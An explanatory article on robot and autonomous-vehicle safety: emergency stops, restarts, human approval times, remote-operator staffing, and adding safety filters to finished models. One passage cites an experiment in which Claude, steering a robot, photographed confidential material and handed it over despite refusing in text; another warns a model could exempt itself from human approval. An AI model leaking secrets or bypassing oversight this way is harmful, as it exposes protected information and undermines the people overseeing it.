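To test the exits, Gill-Lakhowal would withdraw permission at random moments and compare the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing is useful because the dangerous moments may be ones that nobody thought of, but they may also be short. If an exit fails only during half a second of a 20-second task, each test has a 2.5% chance of hitting that moment, and it takes 119 tests to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. If the failure lasts only a tenth of a second, it takes 598 tests. Running that many is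 a lot of work on a real robot but easy in simulation, where researchers on the RESCUE project restarted a robot from saved points more than 128,000 times.

The tests should also measure how long a withdrawal of permission takes to reach the motors. If it goes only to the orchestrator, the robot may finish its current action chunk before stopping. With the 1.6-second chunks in *CLIFT*, a hand moving at 1 metre a second could travel up to 1.6 metres after the supervisor withdrew permission.

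### The unfinished standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that fall over without power. According to BSI's notice of a proposed new standard, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and the service-robot standard ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover legged, wheeled and other mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to ISO's summary, the draft must deal with all significant hazards, in intended use and in misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but the summary gives no rule for how such a robot should stop. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access,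 so it does not cover homes. It also excludes the hazards of dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid, though a balancing robot could cause serious harm by dropping such a load or falling over with it. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into their workplaces.

The standard was a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft by June 2026, with several stages still ahead. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, published by Novanta, a company in the working group, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025 and would end in mid-2028. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months of October 2026, or by about April 2028. If both dates hold, humanoids will start working outside cages a few months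 before the standard is finished.

Technical standards for humanoid robots are also incomplete. The Robot Report describes a study group at the engineering association IEEE that wants measurable stability criteria, test methods, and standards for how a robot should respond when it falls. IEEE (2025) warns that the organizations writing standards may produce conflicting requirements unless they agree on how to classify humanoids and assess their risks.

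### Starting again

A machine that has stopped safely can still hurt someone when it restarts. The orchestrator Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and, according to Google, "autonomously resumes work only once the area is clear." The safety of the restart therefore depends on how accurately the model judges whether the area is clear.

Machine-safety engineers allow automatic restarts where a sensor covers every place a person could be. If someone could walk past the sensor and stand undetected within the machine's reach, a person must press a reset button before it restarts. The button must be placed where the whole area is visible and nobody inside can reach it. Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine either, but only allow someone to start it.

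A camera model has the same weakness as a sensor at a gate, because a person crouching behind a pallet may disappear from view without leaving. Suppose a robot stops 200 times a day for people passing by, and the model wrongly judges the area clear once in 10,000 stops. The robot then starts up near an undetected person about once every 50 days. A manual reset would prevent this if workers always looked first, but workers who press a button 200 times a day will soon stop looking. At ten seconds each, the resets would also take 33 minutes a day.

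How a robot restarts should depend on why it stopped. If someone has crossed its path and a safety-rated scanner confirms that the space is empty, the robot can resume by itself, slowly at first. It should discard the rest of its old action chunk and take a new image, since the person may have moved something. A deliberate human reset makes sense after a collision, an emergency stop or an unexplained fault, and also when the robot has lost track of a person without detecting that they left. If permission was withdrawn, whoever withdrew it should have to restore it. Similarly, in PackML a suspended machine can usually resume automatically, but an aborted one needs someone to clear the fault. By this standard, Cruise's car should have waited for a person after its collision. Its pull-over was in effect an automatic restart, which began a twentieth of a second after the car had stopped.

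### The case for a simple stop

Defenders of simply cutting the power accept that this sometimes does harm, but argue that every alternative adds software that can fail, and that this software has to work when something has already gone wrong. Cutting the power requires one working relay, whereas pulling a vehicle over requires a map, a view of the surroundings and a correct account of what has just happened.

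Bhanot's example program, written only to illustrate the idea, contains such a flaw. The car pulls over for severe or permanent faults, but nothing in the code makes that decision final. If the sensor appears to recover, the score drops below 6 and the car goes back to driving at reduced speed, even if it is halfway onto the shoulder. It returns to normal driving when the score reaches zero. A reviewer can find this mistake in such a short program, but it would be harder to find in a real car's software, which is far longer and has exits that interact with one another.

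Whether a machine should have alternatives to stopping depends on how often stopping is the wrong response. If stopping is wrong 1% of the time for some machine, and software that chooses among several responses picks a harmful one 2% of the time, the software does twice as much harm as always stopping, assuming the harms are equally serious. For a fixed arm behind a fence, always stopping is probably better. For a walking humanoid, cutting the power is harmful nearly every time someone is close by, so even mediocre software for choosing a response would be an improvement.

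The defenders also propose building machines that can stop safely. A robot on a broad wheeled base doesn't fall when it loses power, although it can't climb stairs. A chemical plant can feed in its ingredients slowly, so the tank never holds much unreacted material. These are inherently safe designs, which the general machine-safety standard ranks above any protective device.

Where such a design isn't possible, engineers can back up a more complicated stopping routine with a simple stop. A category 1 stop already works this way, with the drives braking the machine before the power goes off. A humanoid could have two seconds to crouch before a separate safety controller cut the power, whether or not it had finished. If the crouching software failed, the robot would fall, just as it would if the power were cut immediately. The drawback is that the robot could keep moving under power for up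 to two more seconds near whoever triggered the stop. Even two seconds is too long for a car that has just hit someone, so the car also needs a rule against moving at all until a person has checked that it is safe.

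## Whether a person can answer in time

Requiring a machine to wait for human approval works only if someone answers before the wait becomes dangerous and thinks before answering. Supporters value the judgement that human approval brings. Critics say that people often answer too late, or answer promptly but have stopped reading the questions. Stanford Law School warns that a nominal supervisor offers little protection if intervention is practically impossible. It is hard to fix both problems because pressing people to answer faster leaves them less time to think.

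### A time budget

Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre a second is heading for someone's hand one metre away. It needs 0.2 metres to brake, as in the earlier example, so a command to stop has to arrive within 0.8 seconds. An answer from a remote operator takes

t = t_d + 2t_l + t_p

where t_d is the time the machine needs to detect the problem, t_l the delay on the connection in each direction, and t_p the time the person takes to look, decide and respond. If these are 0.1, 0.15 and 2.7 seconds, the total is 3.1 seconds, and the arm would have reached the hand long before. Someone who must read a screen and choose between options may need ten seconds, or 10.4 in total. To leave that much time, the arm would have to move at less than 10 centimetres a second.

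The 2.7 seconds comes from research on cars that drive themselves but expect the driver to take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an overall mean of 2.72 seconds for 520 cases in the literature, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times are measured only up to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so they leave out the rest of the manoeuvre. Some drivers take much longer than average, and a system designed around the mean would give them too little time. But extra time helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

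Real systems sometimes give drivers far less time to take over than the average driver needs. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the request to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports that even seven seconds is often too short for drivers in complex conditions.

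A decision can therefore go to a person only if the machine can safely wait longer than a slow answer takes. The times below are rough, but they differ enough to show, for most decisions, whether a person can answer in time.

| Decision | Time before harm | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an arm that is approaching a hand | Under 1 second | Automatic equipment |
| Take over a moving car | A few seconds | Someone already watching, with automatic braking behind them |
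| Choose a route for a robot that has put down its load | Minutes | A person on call |
| Approve a new furnace temperature while the old one stays in force | Minutes to hours | An operator |
| Approve a PLC program before anyone loads it | Hours or days | A control engineer |

People can still press an emergency stop, but designers can't count on it for the first row.

### The Uber test car

The second row is the easiest to get wrong, because a person in the driver's seat looks like a better safeguard than they are. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, even though an operator was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated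 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the place where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar first detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly, and each change discards the record of her earlier positions |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
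| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, with the car at 39 miles an hour |

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. An alert would probably have come too late anyway, since 1.2 seconds is less than half the average takeover time. When the delay ended, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

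The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, when few people could have reacted in time.

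The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video.

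Uber then restored the second operator, installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, left Volvo's braking on and phased out the delay. The operator's attention still matters, but it is no longer the only protection in the last second. The same approach seems right for robots, since better models will give their supervisors even less to do.

### Approval by habit

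People can also become less careful when they have plenty of time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general.

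The AI agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits approving out of habit better than deliberately changing their standards.

An experiment can avoid this ambiguity by including actions that people ought to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Another group, who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action such as spending money or deleting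 something, let through about 60%.

The rules did worse mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so fewer prompts did not lead to more careful answers. The two designs also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts.

Outside the laboratory, some people stop answering approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make the consequences clear, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. Interviews with software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval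 can come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

All this evidence is about software. A worker beside a heavy robot arm has a stronger reason to pay attention than someone approving a file deletion, but a remote operator is in less danger. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car, which had been safely stopped until then, drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The findings don't include a reason for the agent's mistake.

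### How many machines one person can answer for

Suppose a hundred robots each send two requests for help an hour, and a person takes 45 seconds to answer each one. That is 200 × 45 = 9,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep two and a half people busy. Three people can handle that load on average, but requests don't arrive evenly, so some will come while all three are busy. The waits below come from the standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that answer times vary widely around the average.

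| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait before someone starts on a request | Time to clear 100 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 63 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 4 | 32% | 10 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 5 | 13% | 2 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 10 | Almost none | Almost zero | 7.5 minutes |

Two extra people nearly eliminate the ordinary wait, but the staff would still need a quarter of an hour to answer every request if all the robots requested help together. Answering them all within a minute would take 100 people, one for each robot, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do the rest of the time. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to staffing when a single event, such as a network fault or a change of lighting, can cause all the robots to need help at once.

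Research on robot training shows the same gap between average and peak demand. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often one robot needed help and estimated that ten such robots would occupy an operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't limit how many robots might need help at once or how long they might wait. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots in training. One takes over robots remotely, while the other watches them on the floor and resets them. Each person covers only six robots on average, but the two have to operate and reset the robots as well as answer questions.

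Robots can also take up the time of people who have other work. Simulations in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) include the staff time needed to load, receive and clean the robots. One robot needed about 29 minutes of support a day, while four needed 96 to 100 minutes. Under one dispatch rule, adding two robots raised the late share of urgent deliveries by 0.82 percentage points, because staff who were helping robots couldn't make deliveries themselves.

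A dispatcher can reduce this load by counting the staff time a robot will need before sending it. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), two robots generated 6.5 calls a day under a rule that did this, compared with 16.5 when the forecast left out the robots' need for support. At 2.5 calls per mission, however, the two robots together made fewer than three trips a day.

### The San Francisco power cut

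On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

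Waymo's account gives no number of stranded cars. The Voice of San Francisco, reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, cites 1,593 stoppages from company data and a spokesperson's figure of just over 800 cars in the affected area. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A member of the city's emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

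In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo says that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. An answer normally takes "a matter of seconds", and the car resolves most questions itself before the answer arrives. Waymo also says that the requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions in real time, which is consistent with the time budget above. So few agents may be enough on an ordinary day. During the power cut, however, hundreds of cars sent the same kind of question for the same reason, so their requests were far from independent.

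Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car did what its designers intended, and the trouble came from so many cars doing it at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival may not clear such a jam if the car that has to move first is far down the queue.

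Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet, and cars at dark signals need not contact remote staff. It also created a system for prioritizing problems and said it would improve its coordination with the city. Removing the need for human answers at dark signals avoids the delay and is sensible if the cars handle those junctions well, but it also removes a check that Waymo had considered prudent when its fleet was small. A mistaken fleet-wide instruction could also affect hundreds of cars at once.

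### Making the questions less urgent

A machine can give a person more time to answer by asking earlier. A robot that can't identify which bowl to heat can ask before it picks one up, and a car can ask about a closed road while it is still several junctions away. This works for uncertainty that the machine can predict. Sudden failures are harder to handle, and the monitors described earlier either gave little warning or interrupted many attempts that would have succeeded.

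Asking a person to approve a whole plan also saves time, because one considered answer can cover hundreds of movements. The robot still needs automatic protection against anything that changes while it carries out the plan.

Another approach is to ask people to approve fewer actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approving every action is already straining software oversight, and cites Microsoft's proposal to send reviewers only high-impact or uncertain actions. For machines, impact should count for more than uncertainty, since a model can be confidently wrong. Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests won't be enough to make people pay attention. A company could also mix in test requests that operators should refuse, to check whether they are still reading, though the tests take up operators' time.

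Operators' workload can also limit how many cars a company runs. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will make fewer cars available, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Withdrawing cars in advance prevents some overloads, but a sudden power cut still affects cars already on the road.

How much harm a slow answer can do also depends on the waiting state. A robot that has put down its load can wait for an hour. A single car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but several hundred can block ambulances, so designers have to test the waiting state with the whole fleet waiting at once. In San Francisco, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park. Doing this automatically after a short wait would keep more junctions clear, provided the cars could find somewhere to park and didn't need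 permission first.

### Data that would settle the number

To estimate how many machines one person can oversee, a company needs to know how often the machines send requests, including during the busiest minutes of the worst days. It also needs the full range of answer times, since the slowest answers matter most, and how long each machine could safely have waited. It could then calculate how often answers came too late. Robotaxi companies probably have most of these figures already, but all seven that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office.

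A better trial would measure accuracy as well as speed, because an overloaded operator may keep up by approving everything. It would randomly assign operators 5, 10, 20 or 40 machines and plant simulated requests with known right answers. Telling a 10% error rate from a 20% one takes at least 200 planted requests per group, and more if a few operators make most of the mistakes. The trial should run for months, since Yu and colleagues' reviewers changed gradually, and it should include surges in which many machines send requests at once. The limit for that job would be the largest number of machines per operator at which operators still answer accurately within the machines' safe waiting time. It would probably differ a great deal between a warehouse, where a robot can put down a box and wait, and a hospital ward, where it may be holding a patient.

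## Whether safety can be added after the model is built

A company that buys a finished robot and a finished vision-language-action (VLA) model can add a scanner, a filter on the commands sent to the motors and an approval screen for an operator. Some engineers think this is too late, and that limits, approvals and stops belong in the architecture. By architecture they mean the early decisions about which parts a system has, what information passes between them and which parts can override others. They give three reasons, some stronger than others.

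### What a late layer has to work with

A VLA outputs a list of numbers for the joints. A safety layer that receives only this list has no timestamp for the camera image behind the command, so it can't allow for how far people may have moved since. It also has no measure of the model's uncertainty. Without the arm's planned path, it may approve a slow movement that looks harmless but is the start of a path towards someone's shoulder. A supplier could often provide the timestamp and the path in a software update, so the problem is partly one of access to the code. Uncertainty is harder to supply later because some models produce no usable estimate of it.

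The objection about hardware is stronger. A filter added to a finished arm has to rely on the brakes the arm already has. Braking distance is v²/2a, so a designer who needs to halve it can choose brakes twice as strong. Someone adding software later has to cut the arm's top speed by 29% instead, which slows its normal work. The added software also can't fix a gripper that drops its load when the power fails, or replace an onboard computer too slow to run the check in time. Some hardware conflicts can be solved, though, such as the one that had kept Volvo's emergency braking off in Uber's test car.

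The remaining reason is that a correction can leave the arm in a position that never appeared in the demonstrations, and the model's next action chunk may then be poor. This happened with AEGIS, the plug-in filter described earlier. It is a training problem, though, and more training can reduce it.

### The Therac-25

The standard cautionary example is the Therac-25, a machine that treated tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

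The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built two earlier models with a French partner by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one, and had kept the existing hardware interlocks. The second model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, along with mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number.

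The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks had kept the error from injuring anyone, so nobody noticed it until after the Therac-25 accidents. Few accidents allow such a close comparison of the same fault with and without independent protection.

The Therac-25 also couldn't detect an overdose, because the intense beam overloaded the dose sensors and made them give a low reading. After the second accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed it and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

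In 1987 AECL recalled all eleven machines and added hardware safeguards, including a circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. One clinic had already fitted its own dose monitor. The missing protection could therefore be added later, but the original machine can lack something a later addition needs. In a small example of this, users asked for a printed record to help diagnose faults, and AECL replied that the machine didn't have enough memory for one.

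The safer machine was the one whose computer was added late, while the dangerous one had software responsible for safety from the beginning. This makes the case awkward evidence that safety must be designed in from the start, though people often cite it as proof. Leveson and Turner draw a narrower lesson: "not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control". A factory that replaces a robot's conventional program with a VLA should therefore keep the scanner, even if the model detects people better than the scanner does. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.

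### Cooling Google's data centres

From 2016, Google had AI recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and operators applied them by hand. In 2018 it let the AI control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes eight safeguards that the developers built for this change.

Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. It estimates its uncertainty about each possible action and discards those it has low confidence in. The chosen settings then go through two checks, one in the cloud against constraints the operators wrote and one at the data centre against the local control system's own constraints. The cloud and the data centre stay in constant communication, presumably to detect a broken link.

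Another safeguard continuously monitors for breaches of the constraints. If one occurs, the system automatically goes to a neutral state, and a gradual transfer prevents sudden changes to the equipment. The conventional rules and heuristics remain available as a backup. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's. The developers also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the improvement in energy efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months.

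Only the uncertainty estimate has to come from inside the model. The other safeguards surround it, and the backup rules were conventional automation of the kind that data centres already used. Like the Therac-20, the system added a new controller to equipment that could run without it. The developers settled how the controller and the plant would connect before the AI got direct control. Gamble and Gao don't say how often each safeguard had to act, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. Cooling also leaves far more time for checks than moving a robot arm near someone's hand, because the plant changes its settings every five minutes.

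A successor used a similar algorithm at two existing commercial sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of 9% and 13% compared with the conventional controller, in three-month trials that alternated the two controllers daily. The team modified the building's control system so that it could switch safely between the two controllers. The control system also checked each action and could change it.

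Writing down the limits was harder than expected. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Building managers could easily recognize a violation but struggled to list every constraint in advance. Sometimes the constraints they had set left no permitted action. Adding an AI to an old plant therefore forced people to write down what the staff had known informally.

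Jim Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells this kind of control, according to its *Built on operational expertise*. In August 2026 Phaidra announced a partnership with InfraPartners to combine its AI controls with factory-built data-centre infrastructure, as its *News & announcements* reports. But the approach is still far from standard. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as early-stage. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 31% of respondents would let an adequately trained AI control equipment settings, such as cooling setpoints within predefined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Only 16% would let it reconfigure mechanical and electrical equipment.

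### Checks missing from robot code

Some published code for robot models has fewer safeguards than the cooling system had in 2018. Gupta (2026) reports in *How VLAs Fail Differently* that the deployment script for the open model OpenVLA sends outputs to the motors without checking them against any bounds. The code for π0 streams actions over a network connection without validating them. LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning, has a component that checks bounds, but developers can easily leave it out. Many robot arms enforce limits in their own controllers, so a robot running this code may still be protected.

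Gupta built a layer called SafeContract that needs no access to the model. It keeps each joint within a permitted range and below a maximum speed, and takes about 13 microseconds per step. The limits come from recorded expert demonstrations, because a hand-chosen speed limit cut off many of the experts' movements.

The May 2026 study used the layer to examine how three models fail in simulation. Gupta treats all three as VLAs, although none of them takes a language instruction. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy had to push a T-shaped block to a target, and ACT had to pass a cube from one robot arm to another. VQ-BeT builds its movements from a fixed set of learned codes, and its failures were jerky because it jumped between codes. Diffusion Policy and ACT output continuous values. When Diffusion Policy failed, it tended to move smoothly and then stall. Many of ACT's failures were ordinary-looking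 movements that didn't complete the task.

The table shows how often each signal was higher in a randomly chosen failed attempt than in a successful one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Signal | VQ-BeT (discrete codes) | ACT (continuous) | Diffusion Policy (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of direction | 93% | 91% | 79% |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 88% | 69% | 41% |
| Violations of the speed limit | 69% | 52% | 41% |

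Jerk was a good warning sign for the discrete model. It was misleading for Diffusion Policy, whose smoothing removes jerk whether or not the movement is right. Checking for speed violations, which Gupta calls the most common check in deployment code, was uninformative for both continuous models. Diffusion Policy's successful attempts had slightly more speed violations because they contained larger and more confident movements.

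Gupta concludes that no single monitor works for every type of model, although changes of direction predicted failure in all three models. This signal was noticeably weaker for Diffusion Policy, and because it was calculated over the whole attempt, it may identify a failure only after it has happened. Monitors of this type also cannot detect a smooth, confident movement towards the wrong object, because the mistake lies in the relation between the movement, the scene and the instruction.

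Speed limits are still useful because they can reduce the harm from a collision, whatever caused it, without predicting anything. The study shows, however, that anyone who adds a failure monitor to a finished model needs to know how that model generates its movements.

### Training with the filter running

SafeContract's corrections had little measurable effect on success rates. With the layer, Diffusion Policy's rate went from 58% to 57%, VQ-BeT's from 56.5% to 54.5% and ACT's from 62% to 56%. None of these drops is statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a real loss. ACT had only 50 attempts in each condition, so its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of 13.

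Stricter filters can interfere more. A model that doesn't take the filter into account may keep pushing against a limit and being pushed back, which makes the machine oscillate. The alternative is to run the filter during training, so that the model learns in the system it will later be part of. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this with a small drone, using reinforcement learning and a filter that simulates a few steps ahead. They made three changes:

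- The filter corrects unsafe actions during training, so the drone doesn't have to crash to learn.
- Each correction reduces the model's reward, by an amount proportional to the square of the correction.
- Training episodes start only from positions where the filter can find a safe path.

In the earlier example of an arm half a metre from an obstacle, the filter permits 0.4 metres a second. If the model requests 1.0, the correction is 0.6 and the penalty, with a weight of 1, is 0.6² = 0.36. The penalty is 0.01 for a request of 0.5 and zero for a request of 0.4. Over many attempts, the model learns to request speeds that the filter would allow.

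The real drone followed its intended path poorly when the filter was added only after training. A drone trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also found that models trained with the filter needed fewer attempts to learn and violated no constraints during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a drifting car. The filter corrected the model heavily at first and much less later, and the model learned faster and earned higher rewards than one trained without it.

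Some robots trained with a safety filter can run without it afterwards. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a humanoid trained to climb stairs with a barrier-function filter still behaved safely once the filter was removed. *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoids for forceful work, also removes the filter before deployment. During training, its reward penalizes the filter's corrections. A combined correction of 0.1 radians to the joint targets lowers that part of the reward by about 4% of its maximum, and one of 0.5 radians lowers it by 63%. But *HULK* acknowledges that the deployed robot doesn't inherit the mathematical guarantee. Removing the filter saves computing time, but a filter like the one in AEGIS uses so little that this is a poor reason to remove it. A model can also come to depend on the filter during training, which does no harm as long as the filter stays.

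*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a model can learn the best behaviour its safety constraints allow, even if it has no information about the filter that enforces them. Separate teams can therefore design the filter and the task training. However, the filter still has to run during training, and the proof describes performance as training continues without limit. It doesn't show that a filter fitted to a finished model will work well.

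Most of this evidence comes from small controllers trained by trial and error. VLAs mostly learn from demonstrations, which provide no reward to reduce. Their developers could add reinforcement learning with the filter running, or record extra demonstrations starting from the positions where a filter tends to leave the arm.

### The case for adding protection later

Some results support adding safety later. AEGIS made an unchanged VLA safer and more successful at its tasks. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that first imitated an existing one and then had its actions corrected. This led to far fewer temperature violations than building the limits into the reward, and still saved substantial power.

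Factories have also long fitted guards to machines they didn't design. A plant that buys a second-hand press can put a fence and a light curtain around it without knowing how its controller works. ISO 12100 ranks such guards below a safer design but still includes them as a way to reduce risk. The US Air Force also added ground collision avoidance to the F-16 decades after the aircraft began flying.

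Safety built into a model can also be lost. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude photographed confidential material while steering a robot and handed it to the user, though it refuses to reveal such secrets in text. The institute adds that robot models often run on the robot itself, so an owner could retrain them to remove their guardrails. Retraining the model would not remove a separate scanner or torque limit.

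In each of these successes, the danger could be measured from outside the controller, and the machine was physically able to stop or recover in time. When both conditions hold, there is little reason to insist that protection be part of the original design. A safety layer added later is much less useful if the danger depends on information that only the model has, or if the machine can't stop quickly enough.

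### A contract for each action

A middle proposal is to fix the model's output interface early and leave open what will check the output. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* proposes an "Action Proposal Contract", under which a VLA would send proposals in a standard form instead of commands to the robot. A computer at the site could approve, change or reject each proposal, while the robot's own controllers kept the final authority to stop. Each proposal would have ten fields, shown here for a robot that brings someone a cup of tea.

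| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task intent | Bring tea to the person at the table |
| Skill identifier | Version 3 of a tested routine for putting down a full cup |
| Target state | Cup upright on the table, away from the edge |
| Preconditions | The cup's position is known and the path is clear |
| Constraints | Maximum speed and tilt, and a minimum distance from hands |
| Time-to-live | The proposal expires after 500 milliseconds |
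| State confidence | Uncertainty about the positions of the cup and the person |
| Authority level | Carry out if verified, ask a person, or reject |
| Fallback policy | Put the cup on the nearest clear surface |
| Audit identifier | Model version, site and log entry |

This addresses the objection about missing signals, because a better checker installed years later would receive the time limit, the uncertainty and the intended result in a form it could use. The time limit would also show that some existing designs are unsuitable. *CLIFT*'s action chunks last 1.6 seconds, so a proposal with a 500-millisecond limit would expire less than a third of the way through a chunk, and the robot would need a new proposal or a fallback.

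Ando presents the contract as part of a research agenda and reports no experiment with it. The contract's main weakness is that its fields may be filled in incorrectly. A model that has mistaken a hand for a napkin will report a clear path with high confidence. Timestamps and position errors should therefore come from the sensors and tracking software wherever possible. The model also shouldn't choose its own authority level, because it could exempt itself from human approval. Even a well-designed contract can't compensate for weak brakes on a robot arm.

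### When new weights change the movements

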